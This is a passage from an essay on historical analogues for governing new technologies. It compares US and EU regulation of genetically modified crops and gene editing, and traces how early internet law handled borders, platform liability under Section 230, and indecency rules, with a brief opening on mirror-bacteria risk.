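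Adamala and her colleagues also make a claim about mechanism, and theirs is more thorough than Wald's. No organism has ever had to fight a mirror germ, but they support each step with biology that other scientists had already observed. Immune cells must cut up a germ's proteins to display the pieces and raise a full response, and in experiments the enzymes that do this fail on mirror proteins. People born with certain immune defects die of infections that others barely notice. Ordinary *E. coli* can live on nutrients such as glycerol, which have no handedness, so a mirror version could find some food. Viruses that kill bacteria could not copy themselves inside it, and invasive species show what can happen when an organism arrives without its natural enemies.

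Researchers continued the discussion at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on mirror cells the same year. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who builds mirror molecules, objected in *Nature* that a complete mirror cell is still a long way off and that broad restrictions could hold back useful chemistry. His objection is stronger against limits on molecules than against a ban on cells, which would hold back little research while nobody can make one.

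The experience with K-12 gives some reason to doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Specialists in 1977 trusted K-12 partly because a laboratory strain competes badly in the wild. A mirror bacterium would also be at a disadvantage, since most of the sugars and amino acids around it would have the wrong handedness. Adamala and her colleagues accept that it would probably grow slowly, but argue that a germ with few enemies may not need to grow fast. Scientists can test parts of this argument safely by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins or by growing normal bacteria on glycerol, but they cannot run an equivalent of the polyoma experiment without first building a mirror bacterium.

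## Genetically modified crops in the United States and Europe

In 1986 the US government decided that genetic engineering was an extension of ordinary breeding and needed no law of its own. In 1990 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, decided that genetic engineering required separate legislation. Companies then offered much the same seeds on both sides of the Atlantic, so the two decisions are closer to a natural experiment than anything in the history of nuclear weapons or reactors. The comparison is imperfect because Europe also had different farms, different trading interests and, from 1996, a food scandal unrelated to genetic engineering.

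### Two answers to one question

In *Biotechnology Released From the Lab*, the American lawyers McChesney and Adler (1983) considered whether existing statutes or a comprehensive new law would better protect the environment from engineered organisms. A White House working group took up the question the next year. The resulting *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (Office of Science and Technology Policy, 1986) described the new methods as "an extension of traditional manipulations" that could produce similar or identical products.

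Three agencies would therefore apply existing laws. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) would look for risks to plants, the Environmental Protection Agency would regulate pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration would oversee food. This is product-based regulation, in which the rules depend on what a product is and does, regardless of the method used to make it.

The working group also preferred existing laws for practical reasons. These laws could protect the public sooner than new ones, engineered products were too varied for a single statute, and the group did not want to hold back "an infant industry". The government had an economic interest in finding nothing new about biotechnology, which the White House expected to become "a major industrial force" when it announced the policy (Reagan Library, 1986).

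American regulation of genetically modified organisms was never purely product-based, because two of its tests depended on how the organism was made. A coordinating committee of senior officials from the regulatory agencies defined an "intergeneric organism (new organism)" as one that deliberately combined genetic material from different genera, and agencies used the definition to decide which microbes needed closer review. For plants, the USDA's main test was whether an engineered plant contained DNA from a plant pest, such as a virus that attacks crops.

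The European directive of April 1990 covered any organism whose genetic material people had altered "in a way that does not occur naturally". Nobody could release one, even in a small trial, without official consent based on an assessment of that particular organism. This is process-based regulation, in which a product falls under the rules because of how it was made. The legislators reasoned that living things can reproduce, cross borders and do irreversible damage. The same is true of rabbits and ordinary weeds, so this reasoning does not distinguish engineered organisms from others. The European Community also had a commercial motive. Denmark had passed its own gene technology law in 1986 and Germany was preparing one, and different national rules would have divided the common market.

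The directive exempted a way of altering genes that breeders had used for decades, which was to expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants. A replacement directive in 2001 kept this exemption on the grounds that such methods had a long safety record. The 2001 directive also required companies to assess indirect and delayed effects, monitor crops after sale and renew each consent within ten years. In 2003, two more laws added rules on tracing and labeling.

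### One soybean in two systems

In the early 1990s the American company Monsanto developed a soybean, sold as Roundup Ready, that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. Glyphosate kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need. Monsanto's scientists added a bacterial gene for a version of the enzyme that glyphosate does not block, so farmers could spray their fields and kill the weeds without killing the crop.

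Monsanto petitioned the USDA in September 1993 to deregulate its glyphosate-tolerant soybean. The department had jurisdiction because the added DNA came partly from plant pests, including the cauliflower mosaic virus. In May 1994 it decided that the soybean itself was not a pest, which ended its control over the crop. The department must stop regulating a plant once it reaches that conclusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). Monsanto consulted the Food and Drug Administration voluntarily, and in 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency approved spraying glyphosate over the growing crop. Farmers planted the soybean in 1996. More than 90% of American soybeans now tolerate a herbicide.

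Monsanto applied for European approval of the soybean through Britain, and the European Commission approved it on April 3, 1996, but only for import and processing. Monsanto applied for permission to grow it in 2005, and the EU's food safety agency gave a favorable opinion in 2012. EU governments never decided on the request, and Monsanto withdrew it in 2013, so the soybean was not approved for cultivation. European farmers still feed their animals imported soy, most of it engineered, and shops can sell the meat without a label disclosing this.

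### Substantial equivalence and the patent office

In 1993 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of rich countries, recommended that regulators judge food from genetically modified plants by substantial equivalence. Under this approach, an assessor compares the nutrients, natural toxins and known allergens in the new food with those in its ordinary counterpart. If the two match, the assessor treats the new food like the old one. If they differ in only one respect, such as an added protein, the assessor concentrates on that difference.

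Substantial equivalence is an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how closely the properties an assessor measures are linked to what makes food safe. The policy researcher Erik Millstone and two colleagues criticized it in *Nature* in 1999 because nobody had defined how similar a modified food had to be. They also noted that Monsanto had tested the composition of soybeans grown without glyphosate, although farmers would buy the soybeans in order to spray them with it. Company scientists then tested sprayed beans and found them similar too. That answered the concern about spraying, but the critics were right about the method, because a comparison covers only what somebody thought to measure. Europe had allowed a simplified route to market for substantially equivalent foods since 1997. In 2003 its legislators abolished that route and described equivalence as a step in a safety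 assessment, not a substitute for one.

Critics, including the Indian campaigner Vandana Shiva, have made the more damaging charge of hypocrisy. They say companies call a plant new when they want to own it and natural when they might be held responsible for its effects. Monsanto did defend its patents, and in 2013 it won a unanimous US Supreme Court judgment against Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer who had bought soybeans from a grain elevator and planted them without paying for the technology.

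A patent examiner checks whether an invention has been disclosed before, whether it would have been obvious to a specialist, and whether it is useful, while a food regulator checks whether a food is safe. A soybean can contain a gene that no soybean had before and still make the same oil. Tobacco is far too old to patent, yet it kills millions of people a year. In 2001 the US Supreme Court upheld patents on corn that the seed company Pioneer had bred by ordinary crossing, but hardly anyone thinks that being patentable means such corn needs special safety tests.

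The charge is stronger where ownership affects the evidence about safety, because a company that controls who may study its product should not expect people to take its word that the product is ordinary. In 2009, 26 American insect specialists told the Environmental Protection Agency that companies' contracts prevented them from doing independent research on engineered corn. Most withheld their names because they depended on the companies' cooperation. Seed companies later agreed to allow more research.

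### Food safety since 1996

A comparison with conventional breeding gave reason to expect occasional problems from genetic engineering. In the 1960s, American breeders conventionally crossed potatoes to produce the Lenape, but had to withdraw it because it made too much of the potato's natural toxin. The comparison also showed where to look for problems. In the 1990s, Pioneer added a Brazil nut gene to soybeans to improve animal feed. Researchers tested the soybeans on blood serum from people with nut allergies and found a reaction, so the company dropped the project before selling any.

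*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, found no substantiated evidence that the engineered foods on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones. The committee compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten these foods since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten much less of them. It found no pattern in cancer, obesity, diabetes, celiac disease or autism that pointed to the engineered foods. The committee acknowledged that this comparison could detect a large effect but might miss a small one, because the two populations differ in so many other ways.

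Later research supports this conclusion. In 2018, Elisa Pellegrino and colleagues combined 21 years of field data and found nearly 30% less contamination with fungal toxins in engineered corn than in non-engineered corn, mainly because it suffers less of the insect damage that lets fungi in. In 2019, an EU-funded team reported that a glyphosate-tolerant corn did not harm rats that ate it for two years. Several hundred scientists and other researchers had signed a statement in 2015 denying that there was a consensus on safety. They were right that results for one crop do not automatically apply to another, but they had no confirmed case of harm from the two decades in which people had been eating these crops.

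The American system did seriously fail to control one modified crop. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency approved an insect-resistant corn called StarLink only for animal feed, because it could not rule out a risk of allergies in people. Grain handlers had no reliable way to keep StarLink separate from other corn, and in 2000 campaigners found traces of it in taco shells. Anyone familiar with grain elevators could have predicted the mixing without knowing any genetics. Government tests on people who reported reactions found no evidence of an allergy to the new protein, but the recalls were expensive.

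### Herbicide-resistant weeds

The worst agricultural problem with the new crops was herbicide-resistant weeds. A farmer who sprays the same herbicide every year kills the susceptible weeds and leaves the resistant ones to breed. In 1970, researchers reported that groundsel, a common weed, had stopped responding to the herbicide simazine in a Washington State nursery. By the mid-1990s, a survey by the weed scientist Ian Heap had counted resistance in more than 120 species.

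Monsanto's scientists knew that weeds evolve resistance to herbicides, but argued that glyphosate was an exception. In a 1997 article in *Weed Technology*, Laura Bradshaw and colleagues noted that farmers had used it for more than twenty years with hardly any resistance. They thought weeds were unlikely to evolve the complex changes that engineers had needed to make crops tolerant of it. In 1996, the Israeli weed scientist Jonathan Gressel had warned that the obstacles to resistance were smaller than people claimed, and Australian researchers had found ryegrass that survived glyphosate.

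Gressel was right. In 2000 farmers in Delaware found glyphosate-resistant horseweed in Roundup Ready soybeans, after relying on glyphosate for only about three years. Resistant Palmer amaranth, a much more destructive weed, appeared within a few years. Its resistant plants carried dozens of extra copies of the gene for the enzyme that glyphosate blocks, a different mechanism from the one engineers had used in the crops. More than fifty weed species now have resistant populations. Experience with herbicides in general was a better guide than twenty years of experience with glyphosate, because farmers had not previously been able to spray glyphosate over growing soybeans across millions of acres.

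Europe's experience suggests that genetic engineering is only partly to blame for herbicide-resistant weeds. British wheat farmers have fought resistant blackgrass since the 1980s without planting any engineered wheat, although avoiding engineered crops did spare Europe glyphosate resistance on the American scale. Conventionally bred crops can also give rise to resistant weeds. The Clearfield crops sold by the German company BASF tolerate a different group of herbicides because of mutations that breeders selected. In the rice fields of the American South, weedy rice acquired this tolerance by crossing with Clearfield rice.

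Neither the United States nor the European Union had asked the right question in time. The USDA asked whether the soybean was a plant pest, which it was not. European law exempted Clearfield crops because of how breeders had made them. Canada came closer by reviewing any plant with a novel trait, whether breeders had used engineering, mutation or crossing. However, it also approved the glyphosate-tolerant crops.

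### Both systems under revision

The American test for plants became less useful as methods changed. In 2011 the USDA told Scotts, a lawn-care company, that it had no authority over a glyphosate-tolerant bluegrass, because Scotts had made it with a gene gun and no plant-pest DNA. The grass had the same trait as Monsanto's soybean but, unlike a soybean, can spread as a weed. In a 2020 rule, the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) conceded that using material from a plant pest had not been shown to make an engineered plant risky, and that newer methods could produce risky plants the test did not cover.

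The 2020 rule exempted many plants that conventional breeders could have produced and introduced a review of other plants based on what they might do. The Congressional Research Service reports that certain reviews took only about 41 days on average, while the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and edited plants would escape oversight. On December 2, 2024, a federal court in California struck the rule down, and the department went back to its old regulations, which rely on a test it considers a poor guide to risk. In May 2026 it asked the public for ideas for a replacement. The next month it sent an interim rule to the White House for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). Bergeson's *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for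 Corn* (2026) reports that in November the department was still handling a new corn under the old petition procedure.

Europe had difficulty regulating gene editing. The technique lets scientists change DNA at a chosen place, often without adding anything from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption for mutation did not extend to methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. Changing a single letter of DNA on purpose therefore needed full approval, even though mutating thousands of genes at random with chemicals remained exempt. The judges were interpreting a law that treated a long record of use as evidence of safety. That is a reasonable principle, but the result had little to do with the risk of any particular plant, and laboratories often could not tell an edited plant from a natural mutant.

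The EU replaced this approach on June 17, 2026, with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). Category 1 covers edited plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, within limits on the number and size of the changes. Once officials verify that status, the plants are exempt from the rules on genetically modified organisms, although seed bags need a label and organic farmers may not use the plants. Category 2 covers all other edited plants, which still need approval. The Category 1 test of equivalence concerns changes to DNA, unlike substantial equivalence, which concerns the composition of food.

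The regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, and begins to apply on July 17, 2028 (European Commission, 2026). Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules. Six countries voted against the regulation in April. One of them, Slovakia, has since sued to overturn it, and German organic breeders have filed a separate case (GMWatch, *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). Slovakia argues that the 2018 ruling makes all such plants genetically modified organisms, according to the campaign group SAFE (2026). That argument looks weak on its own, because a court's interpretation of a directive does not stop legislators from changing it. Slovakia will probably have to show that the change breaches the EU treaties.

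The new EU law is only partly product-based, although AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) describes it that way. The table shows how each set of rules treats a herbicide-tolerant plant, depending on how breeders made it.

| Source of the tolerance | USDA rules now in force | EU rules until July 2028 | EU rules from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added genes, some DNA from a plant pest | Review | Full approval | Full approval |
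| Added genes from unrelated plants, no pest DNA | Usually none | Full approval | Full approval |
| A small edit | Usually none | Full approval | Approval, with flexible data requirements |
| A chemical mutation | None | Exempt | Exempt |

European legislators kept herbicide-tolerant plants out of Category 1 because careless use can produce resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". That is a sound product-based reason, but they applied it only to edited plants. Farmers can still grow a conventionally bred plant with the same trait without the approval an edited one needs.

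### Law, mad cows and customers

Engineered crops at first reached the European market under the process-based law. By October 1998 the Community had approved more than a dozen engineered products under the 1990 directive, including an insect-resistant corn that farmers still grow, mostly in Spain. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato paste prominently labeled as coming from genetically modified tomatoes. It was cheaper than ordinary paste and sold very well. Then approvals stopped for more than five years, and the supermarkets dropped the paste. The directive had not changed, so it alone cannot explain why approvals stopped.

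On March 20, 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, British ministers announced that mad cow disease had probably killed people. The EU approved Monsanto's genetically modified soybean two weeks later, and the first shiploads arrived that autumn. The cows had caught the disease from feed, not engineered genes, but the crisis had damaged public trust, and officials were now asking shoppers to believe another assurance about food. Supermarkets competed to remove engineered ingredients, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing.

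Trade both encouraged and limited the use of modified crops. American farmers wanted to export soybeans, whereas Europe grew few of them and already had costly surpluses of other crops, so its governments gave up little by refusing modified ones. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that the halt in approvals had caused undue delay. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether a separate approval law was legitimate. Foreign buyers could also stop a crop in the United States, even though its government had denied that modified crops were novel. In 2004 Monsanto shelved its glyphosate-tolerant wheat because North American farmers feared losing buyers in Europe and Japan.

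A coalition that opposes genetically modified crops attributes their near-absence in Europe to resistance from consumers and the market, in a statement in GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*. The coalition has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its claim. The law gave that resistance ways to take effect. Each crop needed its own approval, so hostile governments could withhold their votes each time, and labels let shops promise customers that they had avoided the technology. Mad cow disease would have damaged trust under American rules too, but governments would have had fewer opportunities to turn that distrust into a halt.

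Gene editing shows more clearly what effect the law had on its own. When the European Court of Justice ruled on edited crops in July 2018, they had caused no food scandal and hardly anyone was selling them. They came under the full European approval system because legislators had decided in 1990 to regulate plants by how they were made. The first exemptions will apply ten years after the ruling.

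## The internet and the question of whether old law applied

The Telecommunications Act that President Bill Clinton signed on February 8, 1996, treated the internet as similar to older media in one part and different from them in another. The first part made it a crime to send minors "indecent" material online, a standard Congress took from the rules for radio and television. The second, Section 230, freed online services from the libel rules that applied to newspapers and bookstores.

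European legislators had regulated crops according to how breeders made them. The internet raised a similar question about whether a libel, a bet or a sale needed different law because people did it by computer. This question had become urgent because the network was moving from government to private control. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts how the US government paid for the early research and then left the main network to private companies in 1995.

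### Borders, horses and code

John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote the first famous reply to the new law in Davos, Switzerland, on the day Clinton signed it. He was angry that Congress had extended the ban on certain words in broadcasting to anything people typed. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996), he told the governments of the industrial world that they had no sovereignty online. He argued that legal ideas of property and identity depended on matter, and that "there is no matter here". Seven countries, including China, Russia and the United States, were putting up "guard posts at the frontiers of Cyberspace", and he predicted that these would soon stop working. He conceded that governments still ruled people's bodies, which left every internet user subject to their power.

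Two American lawyers, Johnson and Post (1996), made a more careful case in *Law And Borders*. They argued that law relies on borders to mark where a government has power, where an act has its effects, whose consent makes a rule legitimate, and where a traveler should expect the rules to change. Online, a message costs the same to send anywhere, and the sender often cannot know where the reader is. They concluded that attempts to control information at the border would probably "prove futile", at least in countries that wanted to take part in global commerce. They expected securities regulators to lose, and they doubted that Minnesota could enforce its gambling law against foreign websites, because a determined gambler could make his connection appear to come from somewhere else. They also argued that if Minnesota could regulate every site its residents visited, so could Singapore and Iraq,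 and every website would have to obey the laws of every jurisdiction at once.

Johnson and Post wanted governments to treat cyberspace as a separate place and let its users write most of its rules. They wrote of "phenomena that have no clear parallel in the nonvirtual world", but defended their proposal by comparing cyberspace to churches, clubs and stock exchanges, which governments already let make their own rules. Their forecast implied that no country could enforce its own rules on online gambling, investment or speech and go on trading.

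In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996), a federal appeals judge, told specialists at a conference in Chicago that internet law was not a distinct subject. He compared it to the law about horses. Courts had decided many cases about people who buy horses, race them or are kicked by them, but a student who read only those cases would learn very little about contracts or injuries. He argued that the way to understand the law about horses or computers was to study the general rules.

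Frank Easterbrook thought the existing rules were poor. Copyright law was so vague that nobody could say when a researcher might photocopy an article, and he doubted that lawyers who had failed with the photocopier would do better with a technology that was changing much faster. Computers made copying cheaper, as the printing press had, but he saw no reason for "movement along a cost continuum" to change the substance of the law. He accepted that the change was large but rejected the usual conclusion that it called for different legal principles. He wanted clearer property rights and standard terms that computers could negotiate automatically. He called his own predictions about technology worthless, and his prediction that China would have to follow the international consensus if it wanted to connect turned out to be wrong.

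Jack Goldsmith, a law professor, responded to the argument about borders in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998). He wrote that the skeptics were comparing the internet with a kind of law that no longer existed. In the middle of the twentieth century, lawyers had given up the idea that a country's authority stops at its border. The US Supreme Court had recently applied American competition law to London reinsurers whose conduct was legal in England, because that conduct had substantial effects in the United States. Even a lawsuit over a two-car crash could involve the laws of several states, depending on where the cars and tires were made and sold.

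He also distinguished making a rule from enforcing it. The island of Tobago could pass a law for the whole world, but it could punish only people or property within its reach, so most people who published a web page had little to fear from foreign governments. Those governments could still control much of what came in by regulating local users, access providers and equipment. Some people would get around the rules, as fifteen-year-olds get into bars with fake IDs, but a rule can work well enough by making evasion harder. Goldsmith expected filtering to improve until a website could choose where its content appeared about as well as a newspaper publisher can. He took no position on whether governments should use these powers.

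The last of the five, Lawrence Lessig's *The Law of the Horse* (1999), accepted that the internet was different and explained why. Lessig observed that a child in a shop cannot easily hide their age, so a shopkeeper can obey a law against selling pornography to minors with little effort. A website could not tell a child from an adult. He attributed this to software, which he called code and which people could rewrite. He suggested a law requiring browsers to offer a "kids-mode" that would tell websites the user was a minor. Two companies made 90% of browsers, so the government would know whom to regulate. He warned against making adults prove who they were, because an ID that also showed citizenship or residence would let governments regulate far more than pornography. His argument would fail if users moved to software that no government could reach.

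### The French case against Yahoo

The first evidence seemed to favor the skeptics. In December 1995 Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service, over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for all its customers worldwide. Goldsmith pointed out that the company then began looking for a way to filter by country, and he treated the worldwide block as a temporary result of poor technology.

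A Paris court tested that view in 2000. Yahoo, an American company, hosted auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and displaying such objects in France is a crime. A French anti-racism group and a French Jewish students' group sued. In May the court ordered Yahoo to block access from France to the auctions, and Yahoo replied that this was technically impossible.

The judge appointed three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could identify 70% of French users. According to the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), the main French association of access providers reported that about 79% of its members' connections used addresses recognizable as French. Those members served about 87% of people who went online from home, and multiplying the two figures gives 69%, close to the experts' estimate. Two of the experts thought that asking the remaining users to declare their nationality would bring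 the figure to nearly 90%. The third, Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, objected that people could lie and that many would resent the question.

Yahoo's own practices weakened its defense. It already showed French users advertisements in French, so it had some way of identifying them. It also refused to auction human organs, drugs, cigarettes and live animals. The judge added that Yahoo could check the delivery address. The judge gave the company three months to comply before it faced a penalty of 100,000 francs a day, about $13,000 at the time.

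In early 2001 Yahoo stopped allowing items that glorified hate groups in its auctions, although it said it did so for reasons other than the French court's orders. The Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006) records that the French court never imposed a penalty and that some offending items, including copies of *Mein Kampf*, remained on sale after the ban. Yahoo had asked American judges to declare the French orders unenforceable, and a lower court did so on free speech grounds. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the suit, with six of its eleven judges in favor, though for different reasons. The Supreme Court refused to review the case in May 2006, according to UNODC's *Yahoo Inc v UEJF and LICRA*.

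The case weakened the claim that borders cannot work online, because a national court found a practical way to locate most users and the company largely stopped the conduct. But Yahoo changed its policy for everyone, so Americans lost access to auctions that were legal in the United States. Johnson and Post had warned that one country's law could govern people elsewhere, and the case supports that warning, at least if the French orders influenced the new policy.

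### How governments enforced their borders

In its gambling case, Minnesota won a 1997 state court ruling that it could sue a Nevada company over a betting site planned for Belize. In 2006 Congress barred gambling businesses from accepting payments for illegal online bets and required banks to help block them, which was close to the indirect regulation Goldsmith had described. Better technology has also made it much easier to tell where a user is. Licensed American bookmakers now check a phone's location before accepting a bet, and refuse customers who have just crossed the state line.

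National filtering has also lasted much longer than Barlow expected. China became the world's largest exporter of goods in 2009 while running the most elaborate censorship system on the internet, so his forecast was wrong even with its condition about global commerce. Freedom House, an American democracy group, reported that Russia, another of his seven countries, began slowing down YouTube in 2024 and blocked thousands of websites that used a tool for hiding which site a person visits. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) summarizes the group's latest findings. Internet freedom declined for the sixteenth year in a row, Iran imposed the longest national shutdown the group has recorded, and only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries it rates as free.

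Democracies have also regulated online platforms that operate within their borders. A 2017 German law gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove plainly illegal posts, and set fines of up to €50 million for violations. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which largely replaced the German law, allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide revenue. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the act. Europe can enforce these laws because large platforms have offices, advertisers and bank accounts there.

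Barlow had some evidence on his side when he defended the declaration twenty years later. Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* reports his strongest example, the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent, which survived although lawsuits had destroyed companies such as Napster. BitTorrent has no central company to sue. This evasion of the law was expensive, as revenue from recorded music in the United States fell by about half between 1999 and 2014. Revenue recovered after streaming services offered a convenient legal alternative, and courts can reach those services because they have offices and bank accounts.

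The worry that one country's law will spread to others is still partly unresolved. In September 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Google did not have to apply a European privacy right to its search results worldwide. Nine days later, the same court ruled that EU law did not prevent a national judge from ordering Facebook to remove a libel worldwide. Companies are technically able to comply with either kind of order, so the argument is now about whether such orders are legitimate. Messages do cross borders freely, as Johnson and Post said, but the two were wrong to infer that governments could not enforce laws at those borders.

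### Bookstore or newspaper

American judges had begun looking for precedents to apply to online services before "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" appeared in 1996. A newspaper is responsible for a libel it prints, even in a reader's letter, because an editor chose to print it. A bookstore is responsible only if it knew or should have known what was in the book. In a 1959 case about obscene books, the Supreme Court reasoned that if a bookseller could be jailed for the contents of any book on his shelves, he would stock only those he had read, and the public would have fewer to buy.

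In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York compared an online service with a bookstore. CompuServe carried a daily newsletter about journalism, which an outside company wrote and uploaded and CompuServe did not review. A competitor of the newsletter sued CompuServe over statements the newsletter had published about the competitor. The judge held that CompuServe could no more examine every publication than a library or a newsstand could, and that it had no reason to know about the statements.

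Four years later a New York state judge compared an online service to a newspaper. An anonymous user of Prodigy, which had about two million subscribers, had accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The judge decided that Prodigy was a publisher because it advertised itself as suitable for families, screened messages for obscene words and appointed volunteers to enforce its guidelines. Stratton Oakmont's leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so the accusation may well have been true.

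Each comparison was reasonable, but together they discouraged companies from moderating. A service that removed obscene messages risked liability for every libel it missed, while one that removed nothing was fairly safe. Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to correct this. Under it, no online service can be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of what somebody else posts, and a service does not become liable by removing material in good faith. The protection does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property.

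The courts still had to decide whether an online service could be liable in the way a bookstore can. In April 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, somebody posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The advertisements listed Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the shirts, as the person to call. He was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to the company repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing.

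In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled against Zeran. He argued that Congress had abolished only the rule that would make AOL liable, like a newspaper, for whatever it published, and that AOL was still liable as a distributor once it knew about the defamatory posts. The judges answered that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so Section 230 covered both. They added that a company facing thousands of complaints would delete whatever anyone objected to, because investigating each complaint would be too burdensome. Other courts adopted this reading.

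The table shows when a service can be liable for a user's damaging post. The last row concerns pirated material, for which Congress wrote a separate rule in 1998.

| Rule | Before anyone complains | After the service ignores a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bookstore (*Cubby*) | Not liable | Can be liable |
| Newspaper (*Stratton Oakmont*) | Can be liable | Can be liable |
| Section 230, as *Zeran* interprets it | Not liable | Not liable |
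| Copyright | Usually not liable | Can be liable |

The special protection upheld in *Zeran* is far from Easterbrook's view that general legal rules should govern the internet. Easterbrook applied Section 230 himself in 2008, in a civil rights group's suit against the website Craigslist over housing advertisements that excluded people by race or religion. Craigslist was not liable, though a newspaper that printed the same advertisements could have been. Easterbrook noted that Craigslist received more than 30 million notices a month and had fewer than 30 staff.

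### The argument over Section 230

Defenders of Section 230 argue that a single post is worth little to a platform. A restaurant unhappy with a bad review can threaten an expensive lawsuit, while the platform earns almost nothing by keeping the review up. Under the bookstore rule, the platform would usually delete the review whether or not it was true. There is some evidence for this from copyright, where Jennifer Urban and colleagues reported in 2016 that roughly three in ten of the removal requests they examined were questionable. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230, adds that the law helps small sites because judges can dismiss weak cases early. Without it, a site might eventually win on constitutional grounds but could run out of money first.

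They also point to what happened after Congress made an exception in 2018, removing the protection for sites that promote prostitution or knowingly assist sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal ads section rather than try to separate the legal ads from the rest. Three years later, government auditors found that prosecutors had used the criminal offense that the law created only once.

Critics of Section 230 point to victims like Zeran, who could not identify the person responsible and had no claim against the company that could have stopped the abuse. Twenty years later, Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend set up false profiles of Herrick on the dating app Grindr and sent about 1,100 men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick and others complained to Grindr dozens of times, but in 2019 an appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred most of his claims. The legal scholars Danielle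 Citron and Benjamin Wittes would protect only services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses they know about. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that Congress knew the difference between a publisher and a distributor, and that courts had wrongly ignored it.

Critics also accuse platforms of inconsistency, much as campaigners accused seed companies over their patents. Platforms say they are editors when a state tries to control what they remove, but deny being publishers when somebody sues. The charge has had some success. In 2024 the Supreme Court compared a platform's choice of posts with a newspaper's editing. Weeks later, an appeals court relied on that comparison to find that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. It let a mother sue the company after its software recommended a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it.

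YouTube grew very large under the copyright rule, so large platforms can exist with a duty to act on complaints. But the duty leads platforms to remove material they should have left up, and it is harder to check whether a statement is libelous than whether a film was copied. In May 2025 Congress created a narrower duty, which gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent. In these cases, the victim's word is better evidence than usual.

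### Why the Supreme Court rejected the broadcasting comparison

The other half of the 1996 law lasted about sixteen months. Under it, anyone who knowingly sent "indecent" material to a minor, or displayed "patently offensive" material where minors could see it, faced up to two years in prison. The government defended the ban by citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court had let regulators reprimand a radio station for an afternoon broadcast of a comedian's routine about seven dirty words.

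In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court considered whether each reason for regulating broadcasting more strictly than print also applied to the internet. Government had supervised radio from its early days but had never supervised the internet in that way. Radio frequencies were scarce, so somebody had to decide who could use them, while the internet had no such shortage. A broadcast could reach a listener without warning, but internet users in 1997 seldom came across indecent material by accident. The broadcasting order that the Court upheld in 1978 also carried no criminal penalty, unlike the internet law under review.

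The justices rejected the comparison with broadcasting but used others. Justice John Paul Stevens compared the web with a vast library and a sprawling mall, and its users with pamphleteers. None of the justices needed to believe that the internet was unprecedented, because they found that the conditions that justified the broadcasting rule were missing. A judge had used the same kind of reasoning to distinguish a crane from a bottle of ginger beer.

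The decision protected a great deal of ordinary speech. Stevens noted that under the act a parent could have gone to prison for emailing their 17-year-old at college about birth control. The groups that challenged the law published information on AIDS, prison rape and safer sex, and had no affordable way to check readers' ages. The power to regulate websites like broadcasters would also have given Congress much more control over political argument. Because frequencies were scarce, the Court had allowed the government to license stations and require them to air replies to personal attacks.

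Two justices thought the obstacle might be temporary. Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, cited Lessig's work and wrote that software might one day divide the internet into areas for adults and areas for everyone, as zoning divides a town. Congress tried again in 1998 with a narrower law, which the courts also blocked. In 2004 the Supreme Court suggested that filters on home computers would probably work better and restrict adults less.

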